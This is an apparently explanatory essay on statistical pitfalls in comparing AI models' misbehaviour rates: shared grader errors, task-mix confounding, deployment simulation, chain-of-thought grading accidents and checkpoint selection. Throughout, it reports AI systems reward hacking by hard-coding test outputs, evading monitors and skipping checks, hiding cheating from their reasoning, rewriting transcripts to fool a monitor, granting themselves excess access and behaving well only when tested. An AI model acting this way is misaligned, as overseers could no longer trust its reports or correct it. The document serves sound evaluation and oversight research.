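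Using a panel of graders doesn't remove the mistakes they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven of its datasets with ordered ratings. Shared errors would produce this pattern, though inconsistent labels could also account for part of it. If three graders each catch 80% of bad transcripts, a majority vote catches about 90% when their misses are independent, but only 80% when they all miss the same transcripts. In the second case, their unanimity also makes the result look more reliable than it is.

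Shared misses also make a common estimate of the total misbehaviour too low. Suppose one grader catches 80 bad transcripts and another catches 70, with 56 caught by both. If their misses are independent, the total is about 80 × 70 / 56, or 100. If they tend to catch the same obvious cases, the overlap might be 66, and the same calculation would give about 85 even though the true total is still 100. A panel of graders therefore needs human labels on transcripts from each model, just as a single grader does, including transcripts that no grader flagged.

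## Separating a changed task mix from changed behaviour

Two models' flagged rates aren't comparable if the models worked on different tasks, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a developer uses an error-free grader on 10,000 transcripts from an old model and 10,000 from a new one. Some tasks have exploitable tests, which a model can pass without doing the work, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. These tasks make up 20% of the old model's transcripts and 50% of the new model's.

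| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with exploitable tests | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%) |
| Other tasks | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) | 20 of 5,000 (0.4%) |
| All tasks | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) | 170 of 10,000 (1.7%) |

The new model misbehaved less often on both kinds of task, yet its overall misbehaviour rate is higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. It happens here because models misbehave far more often on exploitable tasks, and these made up a larger share of the new model's tasks. At the new model's rates, its overall rate exceeds 1.2% whenever exploitable tasks make up more than about 31% of the mix.

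A significance test on the totals gives a z of about 3.0, so a reader who saw only the totals would be confident that misbehaviour had risen.

### Standardising to one mix

Demographers faced the same problem when they compared death rates between towns with older and younger populations. They used standardisation, which recalculates both rates as if the towns had the same mix of ages. To compare flagged rates, the developer calculates each model's rate on each kind of task, then averages each model's rates using one chosen task mix for both.

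| Task mix used for both models | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix (20% exploitable) | 1.2% | 0.92% | −0.28 points |
| New mix (50% exploitable) | 2.25% | 1.7% | −0.55 points |

The new model's 0.92%, for example, is 0.2 × 3.0% + 0.8 × 0.4%. With either mix, the new model misbehaves less.

Both rows are correct. The first estimates how the new model would have done on the old model's tasks, and the second estimates how the old model would have done on the new ones. To predict behaviour after release, a developer could instead use the task mix it expects from customers. The difference in points is nearly twice as large in the second row because the new mix has more of the tasks where the models differ most. The relative improvement hardly changes, at 23% with the old mix and 24% with the new one.

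The choice of mix matters more when the new model is better on one kind of task and worse on the other. If the new model's rate on other tasks were 0.8% instead of 0.4%, its overall rate would be slightly higher than the old model's with the old mix (1.24% against 1.2%) and clearly lower with the new mix (1.9% against 2.25%). Readers can't tell from a single standardised figure which model is better in that case, so the developer should publish the rate for each kind of task.

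Standardised rates also need their own error bars. With these counts, and treating transcripts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points with the old task mix and 0.26 with the new one. The z-score is about −2 in both cases, so the evidence for an improvement is only just significant, and it would be weaker still after allowing for transcripts that share an environment.

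### Dividing the gap between mix and behaviour

Standardisation shows which model does better on a common mix. To find out how much of the published rise of 0.5 points came from each cause, a developer can use a decomposition that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. With w for a task's share of the mix, p for its flagged rate, and 1 and 2 for the old and new models, it is

p₂ − p₁ = Σ (w₂ₖ − w₁ₖ) × (p₁ₖ + p₂ₖ)/2 + Σ (p₂ₖ − p₁ₖ) × (w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ)/2

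The first sum multiplies each change in share by the average of the two models' rates. The second multiplies each change in rate by the average of the two shares.

| | From the mix | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tasks | +0.30 × 3.5 = +1.05 | −1.0 × 0.35 = −0.35 |
| Other tasks | −0.30 × 0.45 = −0.135 | −0.1 × 0.65 = −0.065 |
| Total | about +0.92 points | about −0.42 points |

The change in task mix added 0.92 points and the change in behaviour removed 0.42, which together give the published rise of 0.5. The behaviour term is the average of the two standardised differences, −0.28 and −0.55. As with crossed re-scoring, the split depends on which change is applied first.

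The totals for the mix and for behaviour are easier to interpret than the separate rows. For example, the −0.135 for other tasks arose because a different kind of task replaced some of them, not because they became safer.

### How the choice of categories affects the answer

The behaviour term includes any change in the tasks that the categories don't capture. Suppose the developer finds that some tests in the exploitable tasks are much easier to exploit than others.

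| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit | 48 of 400 (12%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Hard to exploit | 32 of 1,600 (2%) | 90 of 4,500 (2%) |
| All exploitable tasks | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 150 of 5,000 (3%) |

The two models behave identically on both kinds of exploitable task. The misbehaviour rate on these tasks fell from 4% to 3% only because a smaller share of them had easy exploits. When the tasks are split into three categories instead of two, the behaviour term shrinks from −0.42 points to about −0.07, and the mix accounts for +0.57.

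The task mix can differ even within a single category such as "coding". In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that grader awareness was more common in some subsets of its coding environments than in others. Two training runs with the same share of coding tasks could therefore have different rates of grader awareness because one had more environments from a subset where it is common.

Using as many categories as possible leaves too few transcripts in each to estimate its rate reliably. If 10,000 transcripts come from 2,000 environments, each environment averages five transcripts, and a single flag in five gives a rate of 20%. More environments will also appear in only one of the two runs. It is usually better to choose a few categories that strongly predict misbehaviour, and to choose them before seeing how they change the result. If another sensible grouping gives a different answer,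 the developer should report both.

### Environments that appear in only one run

Training runs often add environments and drop old ones. Suppose 1,000 of the new model's exploitable tasks involved operating a computer, which the old model never had to do, and the grader flagged 50 of them. The other 4,000 exploitable tasks account for the remaining 100 flags, a rate of 2.5%.

The simplest approach is to compare the models on the environments they share. With the old mix, the rates are 1.2% for the old model and 0.82% for the new one. The developer should also state that this comparison excludes 10% of the new model's transcripts, which contain 29% of its flags, so that the result doesn't look more complete than it is.

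Sometimes the missing figure doesn't matter. With the new run's full mix, the old model's rate would be 1.85% plus a tenth of its unknown rate on computer tasks, so it would be higher than the new model's 1.7% even if the old model never misbehaved on those tasks. But suppose there were 2,000 computer tasks with 100 flags, and the new model's total was still 1.7%. The old model's total would then be 1.45% plus a fifth of the unknown rate, which would be higher than 1.7% only if the old model misbehaved on more than 1.25% of the computer tasks. The developer would have to run it on some of them to find out.

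### Opportunities to misbehave

Dividing tasks by whether they have exploitable tests is also a way to account for opportunity. It works because the developer can classify a task before any model attempts it. Opportunities that arise only from what the model does are harder to compare.

For instance, a model may cheat only when it gets stuck. Suppose the old model got stuck on 800 of its 2,000 exploitable tasks and cheated on 80 of them, while the new model got stuck on 1,000 of its 5,000 and cheated on 150. The new model cheated on a smaller share of its tasks, 3% instead of 4%, because it is more capable and gets stuck less often. But when it did get stuck, it cheated 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the old model.

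The rate per task is more useful to someone who will give the model similar work, while the rate per opportunity is a better warning of what could happen on harder tasks. But a higher rate per opportunity doesn't prove that the new model is more inclined to cheat, because the tasks a stronger model still can't solve may be the ones on which any model is most likely to cheat. The same caution applies to the browser test described earlier, because each model's navigation determines which hidden instructions count.

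Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 uses a safer rule to decide which sessions count. The judge leaves a dimension unscored if nothing the model did could have made it apply. For example, one dimension measures how the model behaves after the investigator has inserted harmful messages written in the model's voice, and the judge scores it only in sessions where the investigator did this. Because the rule depends on what the investigator did, a model's behaviour can't change the number of sessions used to calculate its rate.

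In real use, a model's opportunities to misbehave also depend on who is using it. Researchers who had a judge model grade 8,600 real sessions with coding agents found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, so it can't happen in a session with no checks. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules for code review. Any model this user preferred would look far more evasive than the rest. The researchers gave results for each model but called comparisons between them unreliable, because people use different models for different tasks. They said a proper comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each agent.

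### Running both models on the same tasks

If both models attempt the same tasks, the task mix is identical, so there is no need to choose categories. Running the old model on the new tasks also shows whether standardisation gave the right answer. In the example with easy and hard exploits, standardising with two categories predicts a rate of 2.25% for the old model on the new tasks, but running it would give about 1.75%, almost the same as the new model's 1.7%.

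OpenAI tested a version of this with real conversations in June 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and use the flagged rates as forecasts.
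4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Having the old model write new replies to the same conversations lets us compare the two models. For hateful content, the simulated rate was 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The rate in real use also rose, from 17.8 to 39.0.

The researchers compared their simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test in OpenAI's system cards made up of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Both methods give each model the same tasks, but only the simulation uses a representative sample. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because it found no extremist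 content from either model. The gap was smaller when cases with smaller changes were included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

An unrepresentative set of tasks can show a rise in misbehaviour when the rate in real use has fallen. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation correctly predicted a fall. Using the same tasks for both models makes the comparison fair for those tasks, but the result may not hold for others.

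The simulation did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the real rate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but on the preregistered measure it was no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast, GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, was much closer. OpenAI made the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

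To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which showed how far the simulation differed from the real product. They also ran it on conversations from both GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's deployments to measure the effect of the change in conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, which used a different sampling pipeline from the real product. Without that problem, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A different set of conversations can therefore change a rate by more than a factor of two, even when the model, the grader and the simulation are the same.

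Rates can also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, the weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer comparing two models' real traffic should therefore use several weeks of data from each rather than a single week.

The method has other limits. It tests one reply at a time, so it may miss how users and the new model adapt to each other over a conversation. The new model also has to continue from the old model's earlier replies. Old conversations contain few opportunities to misuse a tool that only the new model has. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

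Repeating agentic tasks is harder, because the results of tool calls depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model simulate the tool results. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. When a GPT-5.4-based judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in the real sessions.

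### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the results with the rates in real use.

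The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour but are too rough for most comparisons between successive models. Within each category, the estimated ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.57 with the ranking from real use. Using WildChat, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

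The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected to agentic work, such as lying about tool results or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they bear little resemblance to a long agentic task. An outside evaluator would need a different set of public tasks for that kind of work.

Public prompts allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply showed any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, the open-source audit, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Both methods may be measuring the general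 quality of a model's behaviour, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured models from OpenAI, its developer. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### When the list of tasks grows

Anthropic expanded its behavioural audit from about 1,300 scenarios for Opus 4.8 to about 1,600 for Opus 5. Some scenarios begin with a real session that offers a particularly good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. Their number rose from 23 to 163, or from about 2% of the scenarios to 10%.

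Additions like these can change a model's average score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model averages 1.5 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour on the original 1,300 scenarios and 3.0 on 300 new ones. Its overall average would rise to about 1.8.

The models running the audit changed as well. For Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained without safeguards each conducted and scored their own sessions. For Opus 5, different models conducted the sessions and Mythos 5 scored them. A difference between scores in the two cards could come from the scenarios, the models conducting the sessions, the model scoring them or the model being audited.

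The Opus 5 card avoids this problem by including new results for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's scores in the two cards are still worth comparing. If it scored 1.5 in its own card and 1.8 in the later one, the difference of 0.3 would mostly reflect changes to the audit, because Opus 4.8 had not changed.

Even within one system card, two models don't have identical conversations. The investigator responds to what each model does and can rewind or restart, so it may press one model harder than another. For the Opus 4.8 audit, Anthropic checked whether the choice of investigator affected the results and found that switching investigators never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant advantage for the other.

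How developers choose scenarios can also favour one of the models. Some scenarios in both audits continue real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly or destructively, and Anthropic notes that any resulting bias would most likely affect the score for reckless tool use. Suppose an old model has a 20% chance of misbehaving on each of 1,000 tasks, and the developer keeps only the roughly 200 tasks where it misbehaved. The old model would misbehave on only about 40 of those if it tried them again, so a new model that misbehaves on 40 shows no improvement, even though the count has fallen from about 200.

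Running both models afresh removes that error, but it doesn't correct for a list built around one model's weaknesses. If half of the 1,000 tasks tempted only the old model and the other half only the new one, the list would contain only tasks that tempt the old model. The new model would appear never to misbehave, even though the two misbehave equally often on the full set. Choosing tasks at random, or taking equal numbers of failures from each model, avoids this bias.

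## Allowing for a changed training procedure

A gap between two models' misbehaviour rates may remain even after a developer has scored both with one grader, corrected for the grader's errors and compared them on the same task mix. If the new model was also trained with a different procedure, the gap has three possible explanations. The new procedure may have changed how often the model misbehaves, which is what readers want to know. It may have changed only how much misbehaviour the grader can detect, for instance by making the model write less about what it is doing. Or the two sets of transcripts may come from different stages of training.

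### Samples from different stages

The training reviews of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 sampled different stages of training, which can produce a gap on its own. Suppose a run's true rate falls evenly from 3% at the start to 1% at the end, and the grader makes no mistakes. The rate averages 2.0% over the whole run and 1.2% over the last fifth, where it falls from 1.4% to 1.0%. The second average is 40% lower, although both come from the same run. With 10,000 transcripts in each sample, the difference has a z-score of about 4.5. A developer who sampled all of an old run and the last fifth of a new one would find this gap even if the runs were identical.

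Real rates can change by more than this. OpenAI found that during a capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In another test, a model has to continue a transcript that already contains small acts of research sabotage. According to a forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 3%, so the earlier checkpoint was four times as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage, and the later one a little over twice as likely.

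Rates measured late in reinforcement learning can't be converted into rates for the released model either, because later training can raise or lower them. In the log-falsification test described earlier, o3's misaligned actions fell steeply between a late checkpoint and deployment. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, OpenAI found that misaligned actions rose over the same period, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

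The developer can correct for this by comparing matching stages of the two runs, if it recorded the training step of every transcript. In the example, the last fifth of the old run would also give 1.2%, and the gap would disappear. The mix of environments can also change during a run, so the developer should standardise the task mix within each stage.

Runs of different lengths can be compared over the last part of each run or after equal amounts of training. Suppose a second run is identical to the first but stops halfway, when its rate has fallen to 2%. Its last fifth averages 2.1%, compared with 1.2% for the longer run. This is a real difference between the finished models, but it comes only from the length of training, so comparing the runs after equal amounts of training would show no difference. Comparing the last part of each run is more useful for choosing between the models, while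 comparing after equal training is more useful for finding out whether anything else in the procedure mattered.

If the question is about the released models, it is better to skip training transcripts and run both models on the same tasks, ones that neither saw in training.

### Less misbehaviour or less disclosure

Developers generally try to keep a model's reasoning text away from the reward grader. If a model writes "I'll hard-code the expected answers" and loses reward for it, training may teach it to stop cheating, or to keep cheating without writing about it.

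In the following example, a developer grades 100,000 transcripts before and after a change in training. The grader flags cheating only when the model's reasoning mentions it. The developer also has an outcome check, such as new tests that hard-coded answers fail. This check catches 30% of the cheating, whatever the model writes.

| | Before | After, if the model cheats half as often | After, if the model admits it half as often |
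|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with cheating | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged from the reasoning text | 800 (0.8%) | 400 (0.4%) | 400 (0.4%) |
| Caught by the outcome check | 300 | 150 | 300 |

The flagged rate halves in both cases, so it can't distinguish a better-behaved model from a less open one. The outcome check can.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally let reward graders see reasoning text. Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company does not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. An older model isn't necessarily a clean baseline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists a separate, smaller error in Opus 4.6's training and an earlier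 incident with Opus 4. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for reasoning text.)

OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of the chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), found cases in its own training, and investigated whether they had done any damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, assessed an early draft of the results in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected reward grader had scored 1.5% of the transcripts.

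OpenAI had two main reasons for thinking that the damage was small. First, seeing the reasoning text had no easily measurable effect on the reward graders' scores. Second, a general measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI trained models on their reasoning text to see how much training it takes to change what they write. Various amounts did not change the properties it examined, and all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidents had.

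Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed something rare and specific. In the review's hypothetical scenario, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, or 15 in every million transcripts overall, and the reward grader marks it down only in those transcripts. The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and neither of OpenAI's main checks would detect the change. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed mentions of such goals, or of similarly concerning things, at perhaps 3%.

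Even a small effect could matter because these training runs are so large. In OpenAI's check, reward graders with access to the reasoning disagreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access disagreed when their prompts differed slightly. If those two graders disagree 3% of the time, the check could miss an effect on 1% of scores. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If so, 1% of the 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens.

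For comparing flagged rates, OpenAI's evidence is most reassuring about broad changes in how openly a model reasons. It is less reassuring about a category the model mentions once in a thousand transcripts, and many published misbehaviour rates are about that low.

How often a model's reasoning discloses misbehaviour can also change even when reward graders never see that reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems with tests that the models could cheat. The reward depended only on whether the model used the right format and passed the tests. In some runs the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning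 more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A developer who added only this penalty could therefore see a lower rate of flagged reasoning without any drop in cheating.

Redwood names two other possible causes. Developers sometimes train new models on text written by older ones, which can pass on the older models' ways of reasoning. Rewarding or penalising a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons, even when the reward grader is never shown the reasoning.

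### Checking outcomes as well as reasoning

An outcome check is based on what the model did, such as whether its report matches the log of its tool calls or whether it edited a test file. Running the same check on both models shows whether a fall in flagged reasoning came with a fall in misbehaviour, provided the check's sensitivity is similar for both. If the new model has learned to disguise hard-coded answers in the code itself, the outcome check will miss more of them too.

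Outcome checks miss a lot of misbehaviour, so they should supplement graders that read the reasoning. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. If the outcome check in the example caught 3% of the cheating instead of 30%, it would find 30 cases before the change. After the change, it would be expected to find 15 if cheating had halved and 30 if cheating had stayed the same, and these results are hard to tell apart with counts this small.

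Researchers can also measure how much a grader depends on wording. Anthropic ran its training monitor on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably caught, to make the cheating harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but never enough to avoid a severe rating. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But the single rewrites show that a change in presentation can more than halve a grader's detection rate.

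The monitor missed hacks such as doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader to accept it. A model that switched from obvious cheating to these methods would appear to have improved.

### Awareness of graders and tests

Awareness of being graded is particularly hard to compare between models because they rarely express it in writing. For the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic classified coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit their reward graders. It then sampled 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's internal activations at those tokens into short descriptions. A Claude model judged whether these descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and whether the model being studied was only noting that a grader existed or considering how to satisfy it.

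Both kinds of awareness were more common in environments with exploitable reward graders, and the second kind appeared almost exclusively there. The model hardly ever wrote this awareness down, and a grader that read the reasoning text flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder method did. Autoencoder descriptions can be wrong, but a separate measure based on the activations showed the same pattern. Anthropic did this work on another version of Mythos 5, so the results may differ for the released model.

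A developer that fixes its exploitable reward graders could therefore see less grader awareness in the next run simply because fewer environments trigger it. This is another reason to compare rates within each type of environment. Since the model doesn't write down most of this awareness, a modest change in how much it writes down could affect the amount of written awareness more than a large change in the awareness itself.

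Rates in training are also a poor guide to rates in use. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts from the model's internal use. When Anthropic edited training prompts to resemble real use, grader awareness fell only modestly, but some habits that training had encouraged, such as the model announcing that it was following instructions, became less common.

The words models use for graders can also change. OpenAI found that terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common over o3's training and increasingly referred to oversight from outside the task. Noticing this took extensive manual review. A grader prompted to look for words like "test" or "reward" would become less sensitive during such a run, while the behaviour became more common.

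Awareness can also affect how a model behaves when tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took checkpoints from o3's capabilities training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that graders reward finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The two copies of an early checkpoint behaved similarly, but a late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

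These checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to the released o3. But the experiment shows how two models could have the same low misbehaviour rate even if one is honest in general and the other is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is more reassuring. Anthropic found high rates of test awareness in its behavioural audit, but suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested did not dramatically change its behaviour. The audit scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness, which makes them a better basis for comparing models. Anthropic measured awareness in three ways: with activation probes, with the autoencoder and by asking the model afterwards. The results were only weakly correlated, so using different methods for different models would amount to changing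 the grader.

### Choosing checkpoints by their test results

Developers often test many checkpoints during training, use the results to adjust the training, and release a model once it does well enough. The procedure partly guarantees a good result on those tests, so the result is weaker evidence that the model behaves well elsewhere. This objection came up when Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

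Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true misbehaviour rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on 500 tasks. The average checkpoint will have 10 bad transcripts, but the best of the 20 will typically have about 5, or 1.0%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and publishes its score, the model will seem to misbehave half as often as a previous model that scored 2% in a single test. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks of the same kind would give about 2%.

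If the developer has adjusted the training until the tests look good, even fresh tasks of the same kind may miss misbehaviour, because the model may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. A deceptive model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would also pass, so passing does little to distinguish it from a well-behaved model.

The best response is to use separate tests to guide training and to judge the result. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes a separation like the one machine-learning researchers use to avoid overfitting.

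- Audits and monitoring serve as the final test. Anthropic doesn't train against them or use them to try out fixes.
- When they reveal a problem, Anthropic builds a small, fixed test that reproduces it and uses that test to develop a fix.
- The training data for the fix comes from a third, different set of situations.

Early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself more access than it should have. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this. It deliberately made them unlike its evaluations and did not repeatedly check them against those evaluations. If the behaviour then becomes less common in the audit, the model has probably learned something more general than how to pass the audit.

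This answers much of the objection, but Anthropic acknowledges that audit results still influence training indirectly. If a developer keeps fixing whatever the audit finds and then runs the same audit again, it is still selecting for a model that passes, only more slowly. Running a test once, on the final model, avoids this as long as the developer doesn't train the model further in response to the result.

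Using a test's results to guide training distorts a comparison most when it affects one model more than the other. Some of the bias cancels out if developers used the test equally heavily in training both models, but the new model has an unfair advantage if the test guided only its training. It is therefore worth recording, for each test, whether its results influenced the training of either model.

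### One run per procedure

Even a fair comparison of two final models can't show that the new training procedure caused the difference in their misbehaviour rates. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the tasks and the model's own sampled attempts, so repeating the same procedure can produce a model that behaves differently. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a run with a different random seed, the number that determines those choices.

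Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B, a small open model, twice in each of two settings. In both, they first trained it on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then gave it reinforcement learning on problems where cheating worked. In the second setting, the prompt also described the cheats and told the model not to use them. These are the misbehaviour rates on one of their tests, Frame Colleague.

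| Setting | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 65% | 39% | 52% |
| Documents and prompt | 44% | 71% | 57.5% |

If each setting had been run only once, the prompt could have seemed to lower misbehaviour by 21 points (65% to 44%) or raise it by 32 points (39% to 71%). The averages differ by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 19, so the four runs give no real evidence that the prompt had an effect on this test.

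Sampling error probably explains little of the spread between runs. If each rate came from 100 answers, the standard error of the 26-point difference in the first row would be about 7 points. Some of the spread may come from checkpoint selection, because the researchers chose each checkpoint by hand, just after cheating had peaked. The models' average rates across all tests varied less, from 10.0% to 12.8% in the first setting and from 10.1% to 14.8% in the second.

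More transcripts from the same two models can't solve this problem. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true rate between runs of one procedure. With k runs of each procedure, and enough transcripts to make sampling error negligible, the standard error of the difference between the procedures is

σ√(2/k)

Suppose one model has a rate of 1.0% and its successor 1.6%, and σ is 0.4 points. With one run each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.57 points, so random variation between runs could easily explain the 0.6-point gap. With five runs each and the same average gap, the standard error would be about 0.25 points, and the gap would be just large enough to be significant. With one run each, the developer also has no way to estimate σ. Several checkpoints from one run can't replace repeated runs, because they all share that run's history.

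Variation between training runs matters to a developer deciding whether to use the new procedure again, and to anyone who says that a particular change in training made models safer. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore it, because only those two models are available.

Repeating the full training of a frontier model is usually too expensive, but a developer can run the old and new procedures several times each on a smaller model. Changing one part at a time helps, as does including control runs. Golechha and colleagues trained some models in the same way but with cheating disabled. One of these controls also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which weakened the evidence that cheating had caused the high rates in Olmo 7B.

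Small-scale results may not carry over to a larger or different model. When Golechha and colleagues used only the documents, both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat in both runs, but neither of the two GPT-OSS models did in either run. Repeated small runs can give a rough idea of σ and show that a procedure can cause a gap, but the size of the effect in the full model remains uncertain.

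## Deciding what can be claimed when nothing can be re-run

Re-scoring transcripts, labelling them and repeating training runs all require access that usually only the developer has. Most readers of a system card have only two published percentages and whatever the developer wrote about how it measured them. They can still work out how large a change in grading would produce the whole gap between the two percentages, and judge whether a change of that size is plausible.

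### How much grading change would explain the gap

Suppose an old model has a flagged rate of 0.06% and a new one has 0.10%. If the two behave identically, a rise of 0.04 percentage points in the false-positive rate, or four more false positives per 10,000 clean transcripts, is enough to explain the gap. A rise in sensitivity from 60% to 100% could also explain it, if both models have a true rate of 0.10% and there are no false positives. Smaller changes in both can combine to produce the same gap. With a true rate of 0.08%, a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 75% and a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.012% to 0.04% give these two figures.

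*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a general rule, developed for health studies that record an outcome more accurately in one group than in another. If both models have the same true rate θ, either the sensitivity or the false-positive rate must have grown by at least the same factor as the flagged rate. The flagged rate is an average of the two, with weights θ and 1 − θ, so it can't grow by more than half unless at least one of them does.

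In this example the factor is 0.10 / 0.06, or 1.67. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, higher sensitivity can explain the gap alone only if the old grader missed at least 40% of the bad transcripts. The false-positive rate has no comparable limit, since even a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% is a fivefold increase.

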